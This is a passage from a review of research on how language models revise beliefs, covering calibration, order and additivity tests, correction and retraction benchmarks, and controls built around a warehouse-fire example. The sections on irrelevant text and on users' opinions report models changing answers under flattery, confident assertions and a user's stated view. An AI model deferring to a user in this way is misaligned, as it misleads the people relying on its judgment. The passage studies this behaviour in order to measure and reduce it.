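corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

That requires existing outcomes of the same kind, which a scientist working with a new type of experiment doesn't have.

### The slope of outcomes on updates

The Brier score measures the accuracy of the final belief, so it reflects both the model's starting point and its use of the evidence. Igoe and colleagues separate the two with a slope called β. For 256 hypotheses in each area, they sorted the model's updates after each new result into five groups by size. Then, among updates that began from similar beliefs, they compared the odds of the hypothesis being true in each group with the odds in the group whose updates were closest to zero.

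Let *x* be a group's average update and ψ the difference in the actual odds of truth, both in decibans relative to the group nearest zero. Then

β = Σ xψ / Σ x²

If updates are the right size, ψ equals *x* and the slope β is 1. If β is 0.5, a 6 dB update corresponds to a change of only 3 dB in the odds of truth, so a model that moved from 50% to 80% should, on average, have moved only to 67%. A slope below 1 therefore means that the updates are too large, and a slope above 1 means that they are too small.

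Every model's β was below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without reasoning first, meaning its updates were about eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a version of the same model that Igoe and colleagues had trained on this task, and it was the only β whose margin of error included 1. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell in between.

A model can overreact at each step and still end up close to where it started, because updates in opposite directions cancel. After sixteen results, Claude Opus 5 had moved only 1.4 dB toward the truth on average, less than any other model.

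The main known error in β is that chance variation in the model's answers looks like overreaction. Igoe and colleagues took one sampled answer at each stage, so part of every measured update is noise that has nothing to do with the truth. In a simple model where the noise is independent of everything else,

measured β = true β × variance of real updates / (variance of real updates + variance of noise)

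If noise made up half of the variation, a perfectly calibrated model would have a β of 0.5. One trained model gives the same answer every time and still had a β of 0.41, so noise can't explain all of the apparent overreaction. But nobody has worked out how much of it noise explains in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The calculation also leaves out updates of exactly zero. These made up 68% of updates for the model with a β of 0.89, so its β describes only the results it responded to.

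### Which kinds of evidence moved the models

An average slope of 1 could still hide a model that gives too much weight to one kind of evidence and too little to another. Igoe and colleagues had biologists rank the kinds of evidence by relevance. For drug effects, the order was:

1. the same drug in another cell line
2. another drug that works by the same mechanism
3. a different drug in the same cell line
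4. a summary of the drug's effects across the whole genome
5. an unrelated control.

All the models gave too little weight to drugs with the same mechanism, and all except the trained ones gave too much weight to the genome-wide summaries. Claude Opus 5 relied on them especially heavily. For genetic associations, every model gave too much weight to links between the same variant and other traits. The experts' top-ranked evidence was other variants in the same gene that were linked to the same trait. On gene dependencies, models and experts mostly agreed.

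Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is open to dispute. When every model disagrees with the experts in the same way, the experts could be wrong. Relevance also differs from strength: 88% of the results in the drug data are inconclusive, and an inconclusive result for the right drug may deserve a smaller update than a dramatic one for a related drug. The model that followed the ranking best had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.37 between the relevance of a result and the size of its update, but a perfect judge of evidence might not have scored much higher.

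### Order and opposing evidence

Some tests need neither outcomes nor experts. For example, shuffling the reports shouldn't change the answer if their order carries no information. Igoe and colleagues placed one persuasive result at four positions among nine neutral ones, then compared the model's belief when the persuasive result came first with its average belief across the later positions. The difference was at most about 1 dB for any model, and they could detect none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

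Another test is whether two pieces of evidence add up. Suppose report A alone moves a model by +6 dB and report B alone moves it by −3 dB. Together they should move it by +3 dB, and the gap between that sum and the actual joint update measures the inconsistency:

| update from both − (update from A alone + update from B alone) |

Igoe and colleagues took the clearest supporting result for each hypothesis and made a second version with the effect reversed and other details unchanged. They showed the model each version alone, then both together in each order.

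| Model | Average gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.26 dB |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.55 dB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 2.87 dB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering at once | 7.54 dB |

GPT-5.6 Sol is almost perfectly consistent here, even though its probabilities score worse than always answering 50%. This shows that a model can combine its judgments properly even when they are inaccurate.

A small gap isn't always an error, because decibans add only for independent evidence, and two identical experiments with opposite results may suggest that the measurement is unreliable. The order test is safer for dependent reports, since shuffling them shouldn't change the final belief. But it assumes that the order is arbitrary, which isn't true of a series of dated reports where the last one corrects the others.

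In the warehouse case, these tests would distinguish some of the possible mistakes. A model that updates in the wrong direction on B would fail the sign test on B alone. A model that treats the old roof as evidence would change its estimate when given C alone. But a model that responds correctly to B alone could still ignore it when A is also in the prompt, and would then fail the additivity test by 3 dB.

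### Comparing a model with its own likelihoods

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so an investigator can calculate a Bayes factor from the model's probabilities and compare the model's update with it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure based on this comparison, the Bayesian coherence coefficient.

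One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite author. The two hypotheses are Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the expected update is

log [ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

and the observed update is

log [ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

All of these probabilities come from the same model, in separate prompts. The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 comparisons in ten categories.

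The coefficient rose steadily with model size. The smallest GPT-2, with 0.14 billion parameters, scored 0.48, and the 14.8-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 0.74. Across all models in the five families, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. The trend may not hold for the models people use today, because none of the models tested had more than about 15 billion parameters or had received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

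A model can have a high coefficient and still be wrong, because the coefficient measures consistency. For example, a model that thinks melted wiring is equally likely after any kind of fire is coherent if it ignores report A. The coefficient is also a poor measure of update size, because correlation stays the same if every update shrinks by half. Imran and colleagues separately report the slope of observed on expected updates. It was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models in their main comparison, so these models updated less than their own likelihoods implied. A low slope here means that a model updates too little, whereas a low β, which compares outcomes with updates, means that it updates too much.

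Imran and colleagues aren't sure why the slope is so low. They found that it was lower for evidence to which the model assigned a lower overall probability, and suspect that this is because the sentences used as evidence were much less probable than the names used as hypotheses. The probability of a whole sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and variation in the wording could flatten the slope even if the model updates correctly on the meaning.

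### Overreaction and underreaction

Overreaction also occurs outside EDB-Bio. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five large models search for the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions by choosing small batches of experiments over ten rounds. To estimate each model's beliefs, they had a second model read that model's reasoning and assign a probability to each option being part of the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose.

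Their test relies on a property of rational beliefs called the martingale property. A rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next update, because if it expected its belief to rise tomorrow, it would raise it today. It follows that, on average, the movement in its beliefs equals the reduction in its uncertainty. If π is the list of probabilities over the options, then

average of Σ(new π − old π)² = average of (old u − new u), where u = 1 − Σπ²

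If belief in a yes-or-no claim goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50%, it has moved by 0.18 twice, or 0.36 in total, and is as uncertain as when it started. One such path does not prove overreaction, since good evidence sometimes points in opposite directions. But if movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty over many paths, the agent is overreacting.

Noisy measurement inflates the movement here too, adding twice the variance of the noise at every step. Akke and colleagues estimated this excess and subtracted it. When they added noise to the beliefs of a simulated rational agent, the test wrongly showed overreaction until they applied the correction. All five models still overreacted after the correction. Their beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones, which were closer to the right size.

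In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) reached a different conclusion using EvolveCast, a test based on 203 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked small models for a forecast, showed them a news headline, asked again, and compared the change with the change in the site's crowd forecast. They describe the models' updates as often inconsistent or too conservative.

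| Study | Models | Yardstick | Readout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igoe and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether the hypothesis was true | Stated probability | Updates too large |
| Akke and colleagues | Five large models | The model's own earlier beliefs | Judged from reasoning, inferred from choices | Updates too large |
| Yuan and colleagues | Six models with 1.5–8 billion parameters | Change in a crowd forecast | Score from 1 to 10, token probabilities | Updates often too small |
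| Imran and colleagues | Text predictors with up to 14.8 billion parameters | The model's own likelihoods | Token probabilities | Updates too small |

How beliefs are measured doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. Akke and colleagues found overreaction in both stated and acted-on beliefs, and Yuan and colleagues got similar results from both of their measures. Measurement may still contribute, because on a ten-step scale, a model whose belief rises from 55% to 58% may have to give the same answer twice. EvolveCast's token measure averages the probability of the words in the model's answer, so it reflects how predictable the wording was more than how likely the event is.

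Prior knowledge is another possible explanation. Yuan and colleagues suggest that what a model learned in training limits how far new information moves it, although they didn't test this. Akke and colleagues tested something similar. In one version of their task they replaced the names of the chemicals with labels, and in another they removed the chemistry and described the options as cars, animals and trees. The models overreacted in every version, so prior knowledge didn't make them conservative. A model could still hold its opinions about politics more firmly than its opinions about catalysts.

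The remaining differences are the task and the standard for judging the update, which vary together. EDB-Bio gives the model many results, most of them weak. Akke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and in which language models also overreacted to weak ones. If news headlines are typically stronger evidence than a single inconclusive experiment, the same model could overreact to the experiments and underreact to the headlines.

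EvolveCast compares a model's update with the change in the crowd's forecast, which also makes models look conservative. The crowd's change is measured from the day the question opened to the day of the headline, so it reflects everything the forecasters learned in between. In the main test, the model sees only the latest headline, so a model that gave it the right weight would usually move less than the crowd. Giving the model all the headlines from the period didn't bring it closer to the crowd, but headlines are a small part of what forecasters read.

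The case for conservatism in EvolveCast is weaker than its summary suggests. The paper measures the size of updates with squared errors, which are the same whether a model moves too far or not far enough. The clearest sign of conservatism came when Yuan and colleagues asked models whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models strongly favoured "not at all", while the 1.5-billion-parameter model often answered "up" regardless of what the crowd had done. When the same models gave probabilities instead, they usually changed their forecasts even when the crowd did not.

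The evidence for overreaction is therefore better, at least where a model receives a series of noisy experimental results, but it doesn't show that language models overreact in general. In the coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues, the same model could hold a belief too loosely after reading a list of tosses and too firmly after reading a summary of them. No one has yet run EDB-Bio and EvolveCast on the same models. The Metaculus questions eventually resolve, so someone could calculate β for them too, although 203 questions would leave a wide margin of error.

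### Training on outcomes

Igoe and colleagues also tried to correct the updates by training. They used scoring rules that are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual belief. The Brier score is one. If the true probability is *q* and the model states *p*, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, so the score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating or hedging toward 50% makes the score worse.

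Ibis0 is a set of three models made by training Qwen3-30B-A3B in different ways. One states a probability immediately, another reasons first, and the third has a different output layer that produces a number directly instead of text.

| Model | Brier score | Order effect | Additivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering at once | 0.334 | +0.69 dB | 7.54 dB |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | +0.18 dB | 0.94 dB |
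| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | −0.27 dB | 0.98 dB |
| Ibis0, direct number | 0.177 | +1.01 dB | 4.16 dB |

(A positive order effect means that evidence counts for more when it comes first.)

The version that produces a number directly makes the best forecasts, but its β is 0.41 and its order effect is the largest of any model tested. The version that answers at once makes slightly worse forecasts, but its updates are much closer to the right size. Choosing a model by its Brier score would therefore mean choosing the one with the least trustworthy individual updates.

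The training didn't carry over well to new kinds of biology. When Igoe and colleagues trained on two areas and tested on the third, the model kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement in its Brier score. It kept much of its calibration but almost none of its improved ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over partly because, in each area, half the hypotheses are true. There was also some leakage, because 53% of the hidden results in the genetic association test appeared as evidence in the training or validation data. Removing the affected cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

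### Using beliefs to choose an experiment

A model with reliable beliefs should be able to work out which experiment would teach it the most. Igoe and colleagues gave models sixteen experiments with hidden results and had them choose one at a time. Some models simply picked an experiment when asked. In the alternative method, a second trained model imagined a positive and a negative result for each experiment, and Ibis0 calculated how much each would reduce its uncertainty. The method then chose the experiment with the largest expected reduction:

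expected gain = H(belief now) − average H(belief after the result)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a belief of 50% and 0 for certainty.

The first experiment chosen by explicit calculation yielded 0.155 bits on average. No model that picked an experiment directly did better than 0.062 bits, and random choice yielded 0.023. If a belief starts at 50%, 0.155 bits moves it to about 73%, and 0.062 bits moves it to about 65%. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to pick directly, so the improvement came from the explicit calculation.

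However, the comparison favours the winning method, because Igoe and colleagues measured every method's gain by the change in Ibis0's beliefs, and that method chose experiments to change those beliefs. They used the version of Ibis0 that produces a number directly, and its updates are too large. When judged by how quickly belief in the true answer rose, the winning method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than Claude Opus 5.

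### Training a model to imitate Bayes' rule

Another way to train a model is to show it what an ideal reasoner would say. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined models that learned to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, then finds out which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One copy of Google's Gemma-2 9B learned from the users' real choices, while another learned from the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, including those that turned out to be wrong.

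The copy that imitated the program agreed with it 84% of the time on new cases, compared with 69% for the copy trained on real choices. Chance would give 33%. Learning from a fallible program works better than learning from correct answers, likely because a user's choice in the early rounds depends on preferences that the conversation hasn't yet revealed. The correct answer therefore can't be fully predicted from the evidence so far, whereas the program's recommendation depends only on that evidence. With enough data the two kinds of training should converge, because the standard training objective is also a proper scoring rule.

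Both trained copies passed the order test, since shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference. Both agreed less with the program when three of the user's choices were random. The copy that imitated the program made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the program's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy.

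Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to recover what each copy believed about the user and fed those beliefs into the exact calculation. For the copy that imitated the program, this raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors came from imperfect beliefs. For the copy trained on real choices, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests it had picked up information about the user that it wasn't using.

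They also tested whether the model updates its belief round by round or gathers the evidence from every round when it answers. They blocked some attention links so that information could flow by only one of these routes. Agreement fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only gather everything at once, and to 56% when it could only update round by round. The smaller drop in the first case fits the suggestion by Li and colleagues that models work out a belief afresh from the text each time, although agreement fell in both cases.

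## Testing with corrections, withdrawn support and irrelevant text

Suppose the inspector in the warehouse case says that report A described a different building, and the model lowers its probability of an electrical fault from 0.80 to 0.33, which is what report B alone justifies. The model seems to have been relying on report A, but it might have lowered its estimate after any message that sounded like an objection and reached 0.33 by chance. To find out, someone could instead withdraw report C, which covers the floor area and the age of the roof. Those details don't bear on the cause, so the estimate shouldn't move. Another test would be to leave all three reports in place and have the user say, "I doubt it was electrical."

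A good test needs cases where the model should change its answer, cases where it should keep it, and cases where it should ignore what it has just read. A model that always changes its answer gets only the first kind right, and a model that never does gets only the other two right. If half the cases call for a change, both models score 50%. It is better to pair each case that calls for a change with one that doesn't and give credit only when the model gets both right, because then both models score zero.

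Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of comparison in *Belief Revision*, using a dataset called Belief-R. They gave about 30 models a set of premises, then an extra premise that only sometimes undermined the original conclusion. For example, if a guard comes whenever the alarm rings, and the alarm is ringing, we expect the guard to come. Learning that the guard might be off duty casts doubt on that, but learning that the alarm is red doesn't. Models that were good at revising their conclusions were often worse at keeping them when no revision was needed. We would expect this trade-off if models differ much more in how readily they change any answer than in how well they understand the extra premise.

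### Two closed worlds with exact answers

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test in which a program can calculate the right answer after every message. In the first of its two tasks, Rule Discovery, the model gets a list of possible rules about triples of numbers and is told whether particular triples fit the hidden rule. In the second, Circuit Diagnosis, it gets a list of possible faults and a series of meter readings. After each message, the model must list every hypothesis that the evidence still allows, and its list must match the program's exactly.

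Take three of the rules: the numbers are in ascending order, their sum is greater than 10, or the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. If the triple (3, 8, 1) doesn't fit the hidden rule, the sum rule is wrong, because these numbers add up to 12. The other two rules remain possible. From here, the model can fail in three ways:

- Failed stay: the model learns that (2, 9, 4) doesn't fit either. Both remaining rules already excluded that triple, so the list should stay the same, but the model changes it.
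- Failed update: a correction says that (3, 8, 1) does fit after all. The model should drop both remaining rules and bring back the sum rule, but it doesn't.
- Failed isolation: someone insists that the sum rule is the best explanation. The recorded evidence is the same as before, but the model changes its list.

Xu and colleagues run each case three times and count it as a failure if any run fails. These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

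| Version of the model | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| With instructions on handling evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

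The older Qwen2.5-7B failed 97–99% of cases of each kind. Larger models did better in a smaller pilot with irrelevant text in Rule Discovery, with error rates of 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2.

The three-run rule makes the models look less reliable than they are on a single attempt. If a model fails each run of a case with probability *f*, it fails at least one of three with probability

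1 − (1 − f)³

A failure rate of 47% could therefore mean that the model failed only 19% of its individual runs, if all the cases were equally hard, or the full 47%, if it always failed the same cases.

Chance also inflates the isolation figures. Xu and colleagues count an isolation failure when the model gets a case right without the irrelevant text and wrong with it. A model that is right with probability *q* regardless of the text will fail this way by luck with probability q(1 − q). Over three independent repeats, luck alone could produce at least one failure in up to 58% of cases. The original models failed 84–97% of the time, so the irrelevant text clearly affected them. After training, every failure rate was below 58%, so luck could explain some or all of the remaining failures. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B are also rough, since each comes from only 43 cases.

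### What made the failures more or less common

Each piece of irrelevant text promoted a wrong hypothesis. Confident assertions, such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by a wrong rule, did the most damage. Flattery usually came second, and time or emotional pressure had a smaller effect. Outside a closed world, a confident statement from someone in a position to know is evidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations mix evidence with opinion and emotion, and that a model trained to filter out such remarks might also ignore legitimate feedback.

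The original models also failed more often when more redundant evidence had accumulated, and when a correction came long after the mistake.

Explaining the task more carefully didn't reliably help. The added instructions explained what counts as evidence and that a correction can bring back an eliminated hypothesis. They cut Qwen2.5-7B's stay failures in Circuit Diagnosis from 99% to 48%, but they didn't make Qwen3.5-9B better at staying or updating. Its update failures in Rule Discovery rose from 60% to 69%, although with 100 cases, a difference of that size could be chance.

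Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, was much more effective. The score was the overlap between the model's list and the correct one:

score = number of hypotheses on both lists / number on either list

Training in one world also reduced failures in the other, and it reduced isolation failures even though the training cases contained no irrelevant text. The model may have learned to work more carefully from the recorded evidence, so that a confident remark would be less likely to sway it. Part of the improvement is automatic, however, because a model that is right more often has fewer cases where it happens to get the clean run right and then the noisy run wrong.

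Xu and colleagues also stopped conversations partway through and asked the model to rank all the hypotheses. In some cases, the original model ranked a correct hypothesis first but left it out of its list of possible answers. The error may therefore have come when the model turned its judgment into an answer, rather than from losing track of the evidence, as the list alone would suggest. But the ranking comes from a separate question, which may have prompted the model to work through the evidence again. A ranking also doesn't show which hypotheses the model considers possible, so a model could rank a hypothesis first and still think that the evidence rules it out.

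Xu and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect of training by steering. They took cases that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states, and added that difference to the original model. Failures in Rule Discovery fell by 49–92%, depending on the type. They chose the steering layer and strength using the same examples on which they measured success, so these figures are too favourable. With the same settings, failures in Circuit Diagnosis fell by only 13–24%.

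### Losing a reason without losing the conclusion

A correction in BeliefTrack replaces one result with another. Evidence can also be withdrawn without a replacement, and the right response then depends on what is left. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* with a simple selection task. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In one case, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but the answer is still B because B has the highest score. In the paired case, another candidate has a higher score than B, so the answer should change after the withdrawal.

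The ten open models tested, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, almost never got the first question wrong. After the withdrawal, they were right on average 93.1% of the time when the answer should change and 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same, but results varied greatly between models.

| Model | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
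|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Average of all ten | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |

OLMo-3-7B was right in 98.9% of the cases where the answer should change, so a test with only those cases would have made it seem almost perfect. This accuracy shows that it used the candidates' scores, because a model that rejected B and picked one of the other two at random would be right only half the time. It probably compared the scores of A and C and left B out. Some of the written reasoning contains this mistake. In one case, two Gemma models identified a candidate with 774 points as the highest scorer, although the candidate who had just lost priority had 837. They had treated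 the loss of priority as removal from the contest.

A short written explanation before the answer raised accuracy in the "stay" cases to an average of 74.5%. It fixed the problem almost completely for Qwen3-14B and hardly at all for Mistral-7B. Gemma-3-4B became better at keeping its answer but worse at changing it.

Park and colleagues found a similar weakness in two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. On FOLIO, accuracy without reasoning was 30.9% when the answer should stay the same after a withdrawal and 81.3% when it should change. Whenever the answer should change in these problems, the new answer was "Unknown", so a model could get all of those questions right by answering "Unknown" after every withdrawal. The 30.9% figure also includes questions that the models got wrong before the withdrawal, when their accuracy was 63.1%. On bAbI, where the models had to work out a person's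 location from reports of movements, accuracy was higher when the answer should stay the same (64.5%) than when it should change (56.4%).

Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised scores on the "stay" cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. General advice to be careful raised them by 1.4 points. Training on the selection task added 44.5 points on that task's "stay" cases but only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks. A model could do well on the selection task by learning its particular pattern, without learning to reassess evidence in general.

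Park and colleagues also tested whether the models went back to the original evidence or relied on their previous answer, by blocking attention from the last token of the prompt to one or the other. In the "stay" cases of the selection task, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points and blocking the previous answer raised it by 0.9, which would fit a model that goes back to the evidence. But the other tasks showed no consistent difference, and on FOLIO neither block had much effect. The block covered only the last token, which could still get information about the evidence through other tokens that had attended to it. The comparison also used separately generated conversations, so some of the difference could come from the models' first answers.

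### Models that hold on to "yes"

DERELAB (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) is a program that generates puzzles about general rules with exceptions. The puzzles use invented names for made-up kinds of things, so that a model can't answer from what it learned in training. The model is given the rules and answers whether a conclusion follows. It then receives new facts one at a time and, after each one, answers again with yes, no or unknown. In the puzzles about default rules, which hold unless there is an exception, it also labels the fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

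Their main measure covers the moments when the model's previous answer was "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without lengthy reasoning before it answered, and found a statistically significant gap in 17 of 19 comparisons. GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.94 on default rules and correctly gave up a "yes" only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.67 when it answered immediately and 0.01 when it reasoned at length first.

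They interpret the gap as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. But the measure can't distinguish this from inertia. The right answer after a supporting fact is the "yes" the model has already given, so a model that ignored every new fact and repeated its answer would always be right after supporting facts and always wrong after defeating ones. Confirmation bias would require the model to take in supporting evidence and resist opposing evidence, and testing for that would need cases where supporting evidence should change the answer.

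Some models recognised that a fact mattered but did not act on it. GPT-5-mini correctly said 95.4% of the time that a defeating fact weakened the conclusion, but changed its "yes" only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Similarly, a model in BeliefTrack ranked some hypotheses first and then left them out. The gap in the puzzle results may come from the wording, because in ordinary English a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it. A model that understood "weakened" in that sense could keep its "yes" without contradicting itself, even though the conclusion no longer follows under the puzzle's rules.

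The order of the two questions also affected the results. Normally the model answered yes, no or unknown before judging the effect of the new fact. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order, the gap for a Gemma-4 mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, rose from −0.01 to 0.26. They conclude that the original result was an artefact of question order and that the model is biased. The results could equally mean that neither order is neutral, because the same reversal reduced Gemma-4-31B's success at identifying weakening facts from 97.0% to 26.4%. Answering one question clearly changes how a model answers the other, so it would be safer to ask them in separate conversations.

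These results are compatible with the ones from withdrawn support, because how readily a model gives up an answer depends on the task and on how the new information arrives. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost perfect at keeping and changing its answers in the selection task by Park and colleagues, yet it had one of the largest gaps on default rules. A test on one kind of correction is therefore weak evidence about another. In puzzles about categories and subcategories, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. But a model that is reluctant to change any answer would also do well on that test, so ignoring irrelevant facts is not enough by itself to show that a model updates well.

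### Opinions from users and other advisers

A user's opinion can produce an update that looks like a response to evidence. Suppose someone shows the model report A and adds, "I think it was the wiring." If the model's estimate for wiring rises, the report may have caused it, or the model may just be agreeing with the user. A user's guess can also influence which documents a model looks for. But a response to the opinion isn't necessarily flattery. The user might know something about the building, which would make the opinion evidence too.

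Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, deal with this by attributing the same opinion to different people. In one condition, the model sees only the evidence. In another, it also learns that a named stranger believes in a particular outcome. In the last, the user says "I believe" instead. The questions are about how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether an action is acceptable in a given country. The first step measures the effect of hearing any opinion, and the second measures the extra effect of hearing it from the user. This table converts the changes in log-odds to decibans (dB), taking the logarithms as natural ones:

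| Model | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 dB | 5.1 dB |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.3 dB | 2.7 dB |
| Mistral 7B | 1.1 dB | 1.5 dB |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.8 dB | 0.9 dB |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4 dB | 0.3 dB |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 dB | 0.3 dB |

Comparing only the first and last conditions would make GPT-4o mini look more deferential to its user than Phi-4, but an opinion from anyone would have produced most of GPT-4o mini's response. For the smallest Llama model, nearly all of the effect came from the word "I".

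The control is imperfect because a model might reasonably expect a user to know more about the situation than a stranger with no stated connection to it. Atwell and colleagues also think that mentioning a stranger's view may hint at the user's. They compare each answer with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own probabilities. Deference made the error larger when the model had already updated too far and usually smaller when it had not updated far enough, so a model can get closer to the Bayesian answer by pleasing the user.

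Training the smallest Llama on its own most consistent answers reduced the extra effect of the user's opinion from 5.1 dB to 0.5 dB. However, the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 2.9 dB, so the model still deferred to an opinion, almost regardless of whose opinion it was.

Investigators can tell a model how often an adviser is right, so that they don't have to guess how much the adviser's opinion is worth. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out.

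Advice from a source that is right 70% of the time has a Bayes factor of 0.7/0.3, or 3.7 decibans. A model that is 70% confident should therefore fall to 50% if the adviser disagrees and rise to about 84% if it agrees. The two changes differ in percentage points but are the same size in decibans. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave disagreement too much weight relative to agreement.

The researchers also showed the model its first answer in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see the first one and 13.1% when it could. Some of the changes when the answer was hidden were due to chance, because the researchers sampled answers with some randomness. But when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank or agreed with it, the model never changed its answer.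 Seeing its own answer made the model more confident, even though it gave the model no new information about the city.

The same model can therefore seem stubborn or easily swayed, depending on whether its earlier answer remains in the prompt and whether the new information opposes that answer. This is another reason to take each reading in a separate conversation. If the earlier answer has to stay in the prompt, it should appear in every condition.

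### A minimal set of controls

In the warehouse case, six conditions would distinguish between most of these explanations. Each starts with a fresh copy of the prompt containing reports A, B and C, for which the right answer is 0.67, and adds one message. The fourth also includes a second, independent inspection that is as strong as report A.

| Condition | Added message | Right response |
|---|---|---|
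| Repeat | A request to estimate again | Stay at 0.67 |
| Relevant withdrawal | The inspector withdraws report A | Fall to 0.33 |
| Irrelevant withdrawal | The surveyor withdraws report C | Stay at 0.67 |
| Withdrawal with other support | The first inspector withdraws report A | Fall from 0.89 to 0.67 |
| Stranger's opinion | A named stranger doubts that it was electrical | Little or no change |
| User's opinion | The user doubts that it was electrical | The same as for the stranger |

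Several runs of each condition would show how much the estimate varies by chance. The pattern of failures then suggests what went wrong:

- If the estimate moves as much after a simple repeat as after the withdrawal of A, the change may be chance or a reaction to being asked twice.
- If it falls by similar amounts after the withdrawals of A and C, the model is reacting to the fact that someone withdrew something. Its fall after losing A is then no evidence that it had used A.
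- If it doesn't fall after the withdrawal of A, the model may never have used that report, may have missed the withdrawal, or may be holding on to an earlier answer. If an earlier answer is in the prompt, remove it and try again. An estimate that now falls was probably tied to that answer.
- If it drops below 0.5 when the second inspection still supports an electrical fault, the model is treating a lost reason as a lost conclusion.
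- If it falls further for the user than for the stranger, the model is either deferring to the user or assuming that the user knows more. Giving both speakers the same stated accuracy would help to tell which.
- If the model responds correctly in all six conditions, it is probably using report A and ignoring report C. It could still be giving B the wrong weight and making up for that elsewhere, so B needs a withdrawal of its own.

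## What the model chooses to look up and open

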